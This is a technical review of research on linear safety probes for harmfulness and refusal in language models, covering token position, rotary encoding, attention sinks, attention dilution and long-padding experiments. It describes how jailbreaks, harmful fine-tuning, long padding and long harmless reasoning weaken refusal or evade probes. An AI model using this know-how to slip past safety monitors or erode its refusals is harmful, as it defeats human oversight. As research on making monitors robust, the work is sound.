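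In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness was easier to detect partway through a reply at newly inserted template tokens than at the reply's own tokens. Every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens into harmful and harmless replies, they read the hidden states at the latest reply token and at an inserted copy of the template tokens that open a reply. Linear probes on the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes on the latest reply token did consistently worse. In a visual comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless replies became easier to separate with depth at the inserted tokens and harder to separate at the reply's own tokens.

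Before the reply began, the harmful and harmless cases overlapped even at the template. This seems to conflict with the 98.7% accuracy that Leong and colleagues reported, but they used plain requests, while Zhang and colleagues used a jailbreak dataset and harmful replies. If the template mainly represents refusal, harmful requests that a model is about to answer should look much like harmless ones at the template.

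The probe kept working well beyond the depths used to train it. Zhang and colleagues started replies with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text, and a detector using the inserted tokens caught nearly all of these replies at every depth, with few false alarms on ordinary tasks. Gemma-2-9B itself refused only 0.4% of the requests in one dataset after 500 tokens of harmful text, and a version trained to refuse partway through a reply refused 58.1%. This is encouraging evidence that the signal remains stable over distance, provided that the probe is applied to the same kind of token each time. However, the evidence covers one long reply, not a conversation with many turns.

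In some jailbreaks, the harmfulness signal is missing from the prompt and appears only as the model writes its reply, according to *HARC* (2026), which describes a training method that ties harmfulness and refusal together. A detector like Latent Guard, which reads only the instruction, would miss those cases. In a Dartmouth College thesis, Xu used hidden states from early in the reply to separate harmful requests that a model refused from those it accepted, with an AUROC of 0.96.

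### Refusal scores along a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tracked a refusal score through the chain of thought. The score is the probability of refusal estimated by a probe, a logistic regression trained on the last-layer hidden state at the final token of each of 256 examples. The refusals came from a set of harmful requests and the normal answers from ordinary chats. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples.

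On harmful requests, the score in poorly aligned reasoning models rose gradually, levelled off, and then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed template that closes the chain of thought. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in well-aligned models, which had little or no cliff and whose scores sometimes rose at the end. The cliff was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the chain of thought short and made the model answer immediately, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often.

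They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads in the deeper layers that lower the refusal score at the closing template. Silencing the strongest 3% of these heads, by their criterion, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. They also used the size of the drop (the plateau score minus the final score) to choose training examples. On a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops cut harmful answers to JailbreakBench requests from 32% to 5%. Training on all 40,000 examples cut them to 2.5%.

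Yin and colleagues conclude that these models intend to refuse and then suppress the intention. Another explanation fits the scores equally well. The probe was trained on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so it may respond to harmfulness in the middle of the reasoning and to refusal at the closing template. A model that recognises harm but never moves towards refusing would then show a plateau and a cliff, and a model that refuses would show no cliff. The silenced heads do affect behaviour, but this doesn't establish what the plateau represents. Asking the yes-or-no harm question from Zhao and colleagues partway through the reasoning might help distinguish the two explanations.

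### Labelling a two-turn chat

Suppose a user asks "How do I pick a lock?", the model replies "I can't help with that." and the user adds "It's my own front door." In a simplified template, one marker opens each message or reply and another closes it. If each marker, word and punctuation mark is one token, the marker that opens the second reply is token 26. The evidence so far suggests that probes at different tokens would give roughly the following readings.

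| Position | Token | What a probe there probably reads |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | "?" at the end of the first message | Harmfulness of the lock question, mixed with an effect of the question mark itself |
| 10 | Marker that opens the first reply | Whether the model is about to refuse the lock question |
| 11 | "I", the first word of the reply | A refusal that has begun |
| 16 | Full stop at the end of the reply | Mainly the reply's own text, with a weaker safety signal |
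| 24 | Full stop at the end of the second message | Harmfulness of the second message, of the whole exchange, or of some mixture |
| 26 | Marker that opens the second reply | Whether the model is about to refuse now |

Token 24 is the hardest to interpret. The sentence about the front door is harmless by itself and makes sense only as part of a request about locks. A single-turn test has only one message to judge. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) note in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that in a longer conversation, the harm may lie in the current message, an earlier one or the accumulated history.

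"The last token" is also ambiguous. In turn 1 it usually means token 10, which follows a single question. In turn 20 the corresponding marker follows nineteen earlier exchanges, including the model's replies and any refusals among them. If a monitor runs after the model has finished writing, its last token is the marker that closes the reply, and if it runs during writing, the last token is the most recent one. Even studies of the same two places can differ in which token they read. Zhao and colleagues read the last template token before the reply (token 26 here), while Husieva and Alvarez read the marker that closes the user's message (token 25). In a reasoning model, the chain of thought separates token 26 from the answer.

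A probe can fail at a token with a different role even if no part of the model has drifted. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents harmfulness, the second represents refusal, and the harmless average is $(0, 0)$ at every token. If the harmful average is $(2, 0)$ at the last instruction token and $(0.2, 2)$ at the last template token, the two difference-in-means directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, as in Llama 2. A probe that reads the first coordinate with a threshold of 1 works at the instruction token, but at the template token the average harmful request scores 0.2 and is classified as harmless. A team that read the instruction token in turn 1 and the template token in turn 20 would see the same failure and could easily attribute it to the length of the conversation.

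Some directions transfer between roles. Leong and colleagues applied their template probes to the first 50 tokens of replies, and in Llama-3-8B the probes from middle layers, such as layer 14, stayed fairly accurate throughout. Probes from other layers transferred less well. They also used such probes to detect harmful replies and steer the model back towards refusal, which cut the success rates of three jailbreak methods on Gemma-2-9B from 62–94% to 0–12%. The training method in *HARC* uses separate harmfulness and refusal directions for the reply, applied to the average hidden state of the first 32 reply tokens, so it doesn't rely on transfer.

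## How position alone changes a hidden state: rotary encoding and attention sinks

Applying a probe to the same kind of token in every conversation avoids confusing one role with another, but the token's position still varies. The marker that opens a reply might be token 26 in one conversation and token 26,000 in another. Whether this difference alone changes the hidden state depends on how the model encodes token order and on the tendency of most transformers to direct a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is.

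### The rotary attention score

Most current chat models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. Before comparing a query with a key, an attention head splits each vector into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ as

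$$a_{ts} = \sum_{c=1}^{d/2} \big[R(t\theta_c)\,q_{tc}\big]^{\top}\big[R(s\theta_c)\,k_{sc}\big] = \sum_{c=1}^{d/2} q_{tc}^{\top}\,R\big((s-t)\theta_c\big)\,k_{sc}$$

Here $q_{tc}$ and $k_{sc}$ are the $c$-th pairs of the query and the key, $\theta_c$ is the angle by which that pair turns per token, and $R(\phi)$ is a rotation by $\phi$. The second expression follows because undoing a rotation by $t\theta_c$ and then applying one by $s\theta_c$ is the same as rotating once by $(s-t)\theta_c$, so the positions of the two tokens affect the result only through the distance between them.

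Suppose one pair of dimensions turns by 0.1 radians per token, and the query and key are both $(1, 0)$ before rotation. At positions 12 and 2, the query and key end up 1 radian apart, and their score is $\cos 1$, or about 0.54. The score is the same at positions 10,012 and 10,002, which are also 10 tokens apart. At positions 33 and 2, the query and key point in nearly opposite directions, and the score is about −1.

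Different pairs of coordinates turn at different speeds. In the standard scheme, described in full in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest pair in a 128-coordinate head needs about 54,000 tokens for a complete turn. Designers of long-context models often raise the constant that sets these speeds from 10,000 to 500,000, which stretches the slowest turn to about 2.6 million tokens. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that a small model with the larger constant retrieved information from long inputs better than one with the standard constant.

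Under rotary encoding, adding 10,000 to the position number of every token in a short prompt does not change the distances between tokens, so it does not change the hidden states, apart from rounding errors. A probe tested this way would look perfectly stable, but the test would not show how the probe behaves in long conversations.

### How absolute position gets back in

Hidden states in RoPE models nevertheless carry traces of absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) identify two origins in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*

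Causal masking is one way that position alone changes a hidden state. Token $t$ attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its softmax denominator has $t$ terms and grows with $t$ even if the scores follow the same pattern everywhere. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. For token 100, the first token's weight is $e^5/(e^5 + 99)$, or about 0.60. For token 1,000, it is about 0.13. The head adds much less of the first token's value vector to token 1,000 than to token 100, and later layers can use the difference as a rough measure of position.

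The other is the first token. It can attend only to itself, so its hidden states at every layer depend only on which token it is. Many models automatically place the same beginning-of-sequence token there, which makes these states identical for every input. Heads that attend strongly to the first position pass these states on to later tokens. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced this token's initial vector, tokens near the start lost 40% of this component of the position signal. The component's size varied across the three architectures they studied. A common method of stretching RoPE to longer inputs suppressed it, and it grew with depth in a model that restricts attention to a sliding window of recent tokens.

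Both origins of a position effect depend on which tokens come earlier and how many there are, not on the position numbers themselves. This makes a position effect in a RoPE model hard to separate from an effect of length.

### Four parts of a hidden state

Song and Zhong (2024) measured how large the position traces are in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. They ran thousands of texts through each model and split the hidden state of text $c$ at position $t$ into four parts:

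$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over the positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is whatever remains, including any effect of position that differs between texts.

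In GPT-2, an older model that adds a learned position vector to every token at the input, the position part of the hidden states had a relative size of 0.84 on web text. This is measured against the hidden states with the global mean removed and averaged over layers. The figure was only 0.14 in Llama 2, which uses RoPE. But the position and context parts were less separate in Llama 2, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.05 in GPT-2. Llama 2's similarity reached 0.32 on Wikipedia text.

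The position parts also formed a smooth curve that occupied only about nine dimensions in Llama 2. Nearby positions therefore have similar position parts, and a team could probably estimate them at a few positions and interpolate. The study could not test whether the curve stays smooth at 100,000 tokens, because its models accept at most a few thousand.

*Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the position part is small in RoPE models. The researchers trained six-layer transformers to report the distance between two marked words. In a model that relied on position vectors added at the input, removing those vectors from the hidden states hurt accuracy more than removing random vectors of the same length. In a model that had both the added vectors and RoPE, this difference vanished after the second layer. RoPE seems to move the handling of position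 out of the hidden states and into the interaction between queries and keys. In a model with RoPE alone, a single head in the first layer did most of the position processing, and disabling it cut accuracy by about 60%. These were small models on an artificial task, and the test removed only vectors that the researchers had added, so it could have left traces of position from causal masking in place.

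### A position term and a fixed threshold

A linear probe $w$ applied to the four parts gives

$$w \cdot h_{c,t} = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot \mathrm{pos}_t + w \cdot \mathrm{ctx}_c + w \cdot \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The term $w \cdot \mathrm{pos}_t$ is the same for every text at position $t$, so it acts like the constant vector $c$ in the earlier forty-turn example and can make a fixed threshold inaccurate without changing how the probe ranks those texts. Suppose harmful prompts average 3 on a probe, harmless ones average 1, and the threshold is 2. A later position that contributes −1.5 moves the averages to 1.5 and −0.5, both below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 at that position would restore the old error rates.

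Even a small position part can cause a shift of this size. If $w$ has length 1, a change of length 5 with a cosine similarity of −0.3 to $w$ lowers the score by 1.5, as much as a change of length 30 with a cosine similarity of −0.05. Llama 2's position part is small, but it overlaps considerably with content, so it could still shift the score. But Song and Zhong compared position with the general content of texts, and a harmfulness or refusal direction could overlap with position more or less than that content does.

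The ranking stays the same in this example because position affects both classes equally. Suppose instead that the later position lowers harmful scores by 2 and harmless scores by 1. The average shift is still −1.5, but the class averages are now 1 and 0, so the gap between them has halved. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76. In Song and Zhong's terms, the uneven part of the shift is in the residual, and adjusting the threshold cannot undo it.

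Position can also bias a direction when researchers compute it by difference-in-means. If the harmful prompts are all 60 tokens long and the harmless ones are all 20, the direction includes $\mathrm{pos}_{60} - \mathrm{pos}_{20}$ as well as the difference in harmfulness. A probe that uses this direction will tend to score long harmless prompts as somewhat harmful. Pairing prompts of equal token length, as Leong and colleagues did in their study of chat templates, cancels the position part.

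### The same text at 64 positions

Huber and colleagues looked for position effects in Llama 4 Scout by repeating one text. They cut a passage about breakfast cereals to a block of 2,048 tokens, including start and end markers, and repeated the block 64 times to fill about 131,000 tokens. In each copy they read the hidden state at the last token before the end marker, so that token and the 2,047 others in its block were always the same.

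The copies were identical when they entered the model, and so were their first queries before rotation. Rotation made the queries differ, as the formula requires, and the hidden states then grew further apart with each layer. The similarity between the first copy and later ones rose and fell as distance increased, rather than declining steadily, which Huber and colleagues attribute to the overlapping cycles of pairs that rotate at different speeds. At the output, the ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same across copies, but their probabilities and order fluctuated.

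Huber and colleagues credit all of these differences to RoPE, but RoPE can't fully explain them because its scores depend on the distance between tokens, not their absolute positions. If each copy could attend only to itself, exact RoPE would give 64 identical results, so something else must have made the results differ. If copies could attend to earlier copies, the last one had 63 blocks of text before it and the first had none, so context length changed along with position. The experiment also used only one text and one model, Llama 4 Scout, which mixes layers that use RoPE with layers that have no position encoding, so other models may behave differently. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position, but it is decent evidence that identical words can have different hidden states deep into an input, and that the difference is larger in later layers, where it would affect a probe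 more.

In the same paper, Huber and colleagues also compared a small model before and after training it on 128,000-token inputs. The query vectors changed mainly in certain groups of coordinates, especially slowly rotating ones, and changed about as much at early positions as at late ones. If that holds for hidden states in general, a direction computed before long-context training may need to be recomputed even for short prompts.

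### Content and distance in one score

A team might hope to remove position from a model's computation altogether and keep only content. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that RoPE doesn't allow a clean separation. If each pair of coordinates is written as a length $\mu$ and an angle $\phi$, the score becomes

$$a_{ts} = \sum_{c=1}^{d/2} \mu_{q_{tc}}\,\mu_{k_{sc}} \cos\big((s-t)\theta_c + \phi_{k_{sc}} - \phi_{q_{tc}}\big)$$

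A token's content and position affect the score jointly, because the angles $\phi$ depend on content and appear in the same cosine as the distance. For a pair of dimensions that turns by 0.1 radians per token, a difference of 0.5 radians between the key's angle and the query's moves the best match to five tokens back. A word with a different angle would match best at some other distance.

On a task that requires finding, for example, the character three places to the left of "z" in a string, a model trained with RoPE got 11% right, and one trained with a variant that drops the content angles got 95%. The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. In the largest models trained, with 774 million parameters, the variant reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.85 to 15.45.

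Urrutia, Salas and Kozachinskiy (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, found that individual heads can still specialise, responding mainly to position or mainly to token identity depending on which rotation speeds they use. Over 1,000 tokens, the slowest pair in the standard scheme turns by only about 0.1 radians, which reduces a perfect match by less than 1%. A head that relies on slow pairs can therefore match content over long distances with little effect from RoPE. If the heads that detect harmful content rely on slow pairs, distance alone should barely affect them, but none of these papers tested that.

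### Why attention collects on the first token

Attention weights always sum to one, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no earlier token is relevant to it. Lowering every score equally doesn't change the weights. Three tokens that all score −5 get one third each, just as they would if they all scored 0. The head can still add almost nothing to the residual stream if it gives most of its weight to a token whose value vector is small or carries no specific information. The first token is a convenient choice because every later token can attend to it. A token that receives attention in this way is called an attention sink.

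Qiu and colleagues found that a model with 15 billion parameters sent 46.7% of its attention to the first token, averaged over layers, and 83% in one layer (cited in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). Models also come to depend on this sink. Predictions become far worse when software drops the oldest tokens to save memory, but they recover if it keeps just the first four. An application that trims old turns from a long conversation could therefore disturb hidden states much more than losing the text alone would.

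Rizwan and colleagues traced the attention sink to the training objective using models with about a million parameters. When they trained a model to predict a token at every position, 31.6% of attention went to the first token. When they trained the same model only to answer the question at the end, the first token received 4.9% of attention, and the model answered about equally well. A model trained to predict every token has to produce an output at many positions where it has little to look up.

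In their measurements, the first token, which acts as the sink, got 31.6% of attention in inputs of 96 tokens and 12.6% in inputs of 768 tokens. Its share fell mostly because attention was divided among more tokens. Measured against an even split, the first token went from getting about 30 times an even share to about 97 times.

### Massive activations and a constant first token

The first token's hidden state also usually has massive activations, which are values in the hundreds or thousands in a few coordinates, while ordinary coordinates stay small. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through several models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes the extreme values into the residual stream, and the second-to-last layer cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. They are therefore present throughout the middle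 layers, where many safety probes read.

In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary develop an extreme hidden state when they come first. The first token attends only to itself, so the attention step reduces to a fixed linear transformation, which pushes nearly every token's hidden state towards the direction that triggers the MLP.

Each layer then normalises the hidden state before using it, by dividing the vector by its length and multiplying by the square root of the number of coordinates. For example, two first tokens with hidden states $(1000, 3, -2)$ and $(1000, -4, 5)$ become roughly $(1.73, 0.005, -0.003)$ and $(1.73, -0.007, 0.009)$. The second and third coordinates, which distinguished them, are now almost zero. Attention heads in every later layer therefore receive nearly the same vector whatever the first token is, and they can learn queries that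 reliably match it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirms this stability in Qwen3-4B, which has no automatic beginning-of-sequence token. Once the massive activation had appeared, the first token's hidden state still pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs.

Sun and colleagues report that full stops and newlines can also develop massive activations. Many probes read these tokens, since instructions often end in a full stop. Later layers would get little specific information from such a token, but a probe that reads the hidden state before normalisation could still use the smaller coordinates.

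### Which causes which

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same token, but papers from 2026 disagree about how they are related. Shi and colleagues treat the massive activation as the origin of the sink. In the models they studied, the massive activation appears abruptly in a single layer (the seventh in Qwen3-4B), and sinks emerge in the next layer. Masking some of the coordinates that dominate the first token's hidden state partly weakened the sinks.

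Sun and colleagues consider the link between attention sinks and very large activations a by-product of how transformers are usually built. They trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one component at a time. Rearranging the normalisation steps cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, but the sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are among attention heads, fell only from 46% to 42%. When they instead trained a model only on its predictions at later positions, where a long text precedes each token, the sink ratio fell to 8% while the largest activation rose above 42,000.

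In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found evidence that massive activations contribute to sinks. Disabling the parts of the key computation that read the three most extreme coordinates reduced attention to the first token to 65% of its normal level. Replacing the first position's learned vector with the second's reduced it to 3%. But many models without learned position vectors also form sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues doubt that one mechanism explains all sinks.

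In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) examined 50 prompts in Qwen3. The jump in activation came at layer 6 for all 50, but sinks formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40, so the jump cannot have caused the sinks at layer 3.

Sun and colleagues have the better case, because they produced massive activations and attention sinks each largely without the other. Massive activations seem to be one way sinks form, and perhaps the usual one, but they aren't required. A team that picks a model without massive activations can't assume it has no attention sinks.

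### Probes that average over all tokens

Some monitors average the hidden states of all tokens and apply a probe to the result. Massive activations can distort that average. Suppose the first token has a coordinate of 3,000 and the probe gives that coordinate a weight of 0.1. The product, 300, is divided by the number of tokens, so it adds 1.5 to the score of a 200-token input but only 0.15 to that of a 2,000-token input. A threshold chosen on the shorter inputs would be 1.35 too high for equally harmful longer ones.

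Researchers can also introduce the distortion when they compute the direction. If each harmful prompt has 20 tokens and each harmless one has 15, the extreme coordinate might average 150 across a harmful prompt's tokens and 200 across a harmless one's. The difference of −50 would be far larger than the differences in ordinary coordinates, which might be 1 or 2, so the resulting probe would mostly measure length.

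None of these sink studies measured the effect on a safety probe, so its size is unknown. A team can easily prevent it by leaving the first token and any other extreme tokens out of the average, or by normalising each hidden state before averaging. A probe that reads only the last token avoids the extreme values unless that token has them too, but the sink can still affect it indirectly through the value vectors that attention heads copy from the first token.

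### Gated and linear attention

Gated attention, a newer design, gives heads a way to contribute almost nothing without a sink. It multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's hidden state. When these numbers are close to 0, so is the head's output. In the models that Sun and colleagues trained, these gates reduced the sink ratio from 46% to 4.5% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 202, with no loss in prediction quality. Gates with fixed values had little effect on sinks. In a comparison by Qiu and colleagues, cited by Rizwan and colleagues, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

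Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce this in their tiny models. The share was 31.6% without a gate and 26.1% with one, but this difference is well within the variation between training runs, since runs without a gate ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The models' gates were open most of the time, with an average value of 0.69 against 0.12 in the large model. The tiny models had probably not trained for long enough to use the gates, so this result is only weak evidence about large models.

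Linear attention removes the cause of sinks more directly. It replaces the softmax with a running summary of fixed size, so no weights have to sum to one. Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and gated attention in the other 24. It has no explicit position encoding, because the gradual decay of the summary conveys order. According to Rizwan and colleagues, its developers published benchmark scores but no sink measurements, and the published measurements for gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens. Gating therefore looks effective in large models at moderate lengths, but there is no evidence for mixed designs at a million tokens. Even without a sink, the denominator in any softmax layer still grows with the input, so position can still leave traces in the hidden state.

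### What is known about refusal

One study connects sinks with safety. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model face the risk that harmful examples in a customer's data will undo its refusals. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, measured for each attention head $h$ the average attention $\alpha_h$ that other tokens pay to the sink. They did this for harmful requests with harmful answers ($X_m$) and for harmful requests with refusals ($X_r$), and defined the head's sink divergence as

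$$d_h = \alpha_h(X_m) - \alpha_h(X_r)$$

Roughly half of the heads had a positive value. As the share of harmful training examples rose from 0 to 50%, the number of positive heads rose as well, though in the example they report it went only from 553 to 580. Disabling positive heads after fine-tuning made the model less harmful. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the caption of the relevant figure and the rest of the argument agree on this reading.)

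Liu and colleagues then added a penalty for positive sink divergence to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Without a defence, 27.6% of its answers to new harmful instructions were unsafe. The penalty reduced this to 8.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best alternative defence. The model also did slightly better on the maths problems it was meant to learn.

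The penalty clearly works in this setting, but why it works is less certain. Refusals are often shorter than harmful answers, and the sink's share of attention depends on length, so sink divergence may partly reflect this difference in length.

*Surgery* compares two kinds of answer to the same requests and changes the model's weights through training. Its main experiments do not vary the context length for a finished model or measure the refusal direction, so they do not support the argument that long conversations weaken refusal by lowering the sink's share of attention.

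A search found no direct measurements of the refusal direction at shifted positions with the text held fixed. Recent work such as *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still computes the direction from the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless single-turn prompts. Husieva and Alvarez tracked harmfulness and refusal-related directions through multi-turn attacks and found that the harmfulness directions generally separated cases better. But the content and length of the conversation changed along with position from turn to turn, so the result can't be attributed to position.

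Zhang and colleagues' detector for harmful replies kept working at inserted template tokens after as many as 2,500 tokens of harmful text, which offers some indirect reassurance. Over that range, any position term must have been small compared with the gap between harmful and harmless cases. It is an open question whether the same is true at 100,000 tokens, or for refusal instead of harmfulness.

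Researchers could test this directly on an open model, with little compute, by leaving the first token at its usual position and adding 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 to the position numbers of all the others. The text, the number of tokens and the distances between the later tokens would stay the same, and only their distance from the sink would change. If the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts shifted by the same amount, a new threshold would be enough, but if they moved closer together, the direction would be separating the prompts less well at that distance. The test would not capture the effect of the softmax denominator, which grows only when there are more tokens to attend to.

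## How a longer context divides attention, and what padding does to refusal

Every new token in a context adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, so if the existing scores stay the same, the weight on each earlier token falls. Researchers call this attention dilution. The important tokens can lose very little of their weight or nearly all of it, depending on how far their scores exceed the others.

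### The share left for a harmful request

Suppose an attention head at the end of a prompt picks out harmful requests. The request has $m$ tokens, and each gets a score (or logit) of $s$. The attention sink gets a score of $g$, and the other $n - m$ tokens get 0. The request's share of the head's attention is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{m e^{s}}{m e^{s} + (n - m) + e^{g}}$$

With $m = 20$, $s = 4$ and $g = 8$, the request contributes about 1,092 to the denominator, the sink about 2,981, and each remaining token 1.

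| Tokens, not counting the sink | Request's share | Sink's share | Request's share if there is no sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 26% | 70% | 86% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 49% | 36% |
| 200,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The sink gets most of the attention in a short prompt, but it also reduces how much attention the request loses when text is added. As the prompt grows from 200 to 2,000 tokens, the request loses less than a third of its share with a sink and more than half without one. At 200,000 tokens the sink makes almost no difference, because ordinary tokens get at least 98% of the attention either way.

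If the value vector of each token in a harmful request adds 5 along the refusal direction and every other token's adds 0, the head contributes 1.3 at 200 tokens, 0.9 at 2,000 and 0.03 at 200,000. For a harmless request, it contributes 0 at every length, so the gap between harmful and harmless requests almost disappears as the context grows, although its direction stays the same.

In a real model, the padding usually contributes something too. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small model to find the one document in its context that answers a question. With 500 documents, the right one supplied 0.91 of the attention output at layer 19. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, it supplied 0.01. The total size of the output fell by only 36%, so the layer still wrote a large vector into the residual stream, but nearly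 all of it came from irrelevant documents. If refusal heads behave the same way, a long context would replace the request's contribution with the padding's, which could point in either direction along the refusal axis. However, the model had trained on only 256 documents at a time, so the drop in the right document's share may partly reflect the unfamiliar length.

### How scores would have to grow

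Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, derived how large the score gap must be for $m$ tokens to keep a share $c$ of the attention. With no sink, the condition is

$$s \ge \ln\left(\frac{n-m}{m}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

For 20 tokens to keep half of the attention, their scores before the softmax must exceed the other tokens' scores by 2.2 in a context of 200 tokens, 4.6 at 2,000 and 9.2 at 200,000. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to this gap.

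*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The paper also measures the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head of two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model. A head with a gap of 5.7 can put at most about 3% of its attention on 20 tokens out of 200,000. The widest gaps, 14.8 and 32.7, would let a head put nearly all of its attention on those 20 tokens. Dilution should therefore affect some heads badly and others hardly at all, but neither paper measured the heads that drive refusal.

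Models can learn part of the correction if their design allows it. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) gave a small model a separate learnable multiplier for its attention scores at each context length up to 1,024 tokens. After training, the multipliers closely followed a curve $a \log n + b$, which is the kind of growth the inequality requires. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) had already proposed multiplying scores by $\log n$.

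According to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026), proposed scaling rules range from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$, and the right choice depends on how many tokens score close to the top one. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that different heads need different scaling factors.

In practice, scaling helps only partly. With 10,000 documents, it raised the document-finding model's accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%, but the right document still received only 1.9% of the attention at layer 19. An extra learned sink raised accuracy only to 2.5%.

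In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 8,000-token inputs, tested them on longer ones, and measured the entropy of attention, which is higher when attention is more spread out. At 64,000 tokens, entropy in a standard model had changed by an average of 2.6 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms), and logarithmic scaling halved this change. In two sparse designs, where each token attends to a limited number of blocks of text, entropy changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 nats. One of these designs still became poor at finding information in long inputs, because it stopped ranking the right blocks first. A sparse model could likewise keep its attention focused and miss the block that contains a harmful request.

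Length can also hurt performance without dilution. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the relevant tokens. Masked tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator, so dilution can't explain that drop. The masked input still differed from the short version in the distance between the information and the question, which affects attention scores under rotary encoding.

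In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that long stretches of harmless reasoning can weaken the refusal signal in reasoning models.

### Harmful agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment in which one model refused less as padding grew, but another refused much more. If dilution were the main influence on refusal, both models would have refused less.

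Hadeliya and colleagues used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that take several steps and use simulated tools, such as a search engine or a way to post on social media. It also includes benign counterparts to these tasks. Its public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. They chose the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that poor planning would not obscure the effect of length. They scored how much of each task the model completed. A separate language model, which did not see the padding, judged whether the tested model had refused.

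There were four kinds of padding:

- random tokens
- passages of fiction unrelated to the task
- Wikipedia articles and textbook passages related to the task's category
- descriptions of other tasks, which the model was told to ignore

The padding went either before the task description or after it. The main results come from random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on benign tasks |
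|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80%, by a disputed amount | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, with no tests beyond that |

The paper gives two different figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate with 200,000 tokens of padding. The abstract gives about 10%, while the results section gives half the starting rate, which would be about 40%. The drop is large either way. If 40% is correct, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1-nano started far apart and ended at about the same rate, which could happen if neither model was still responding much to the task.

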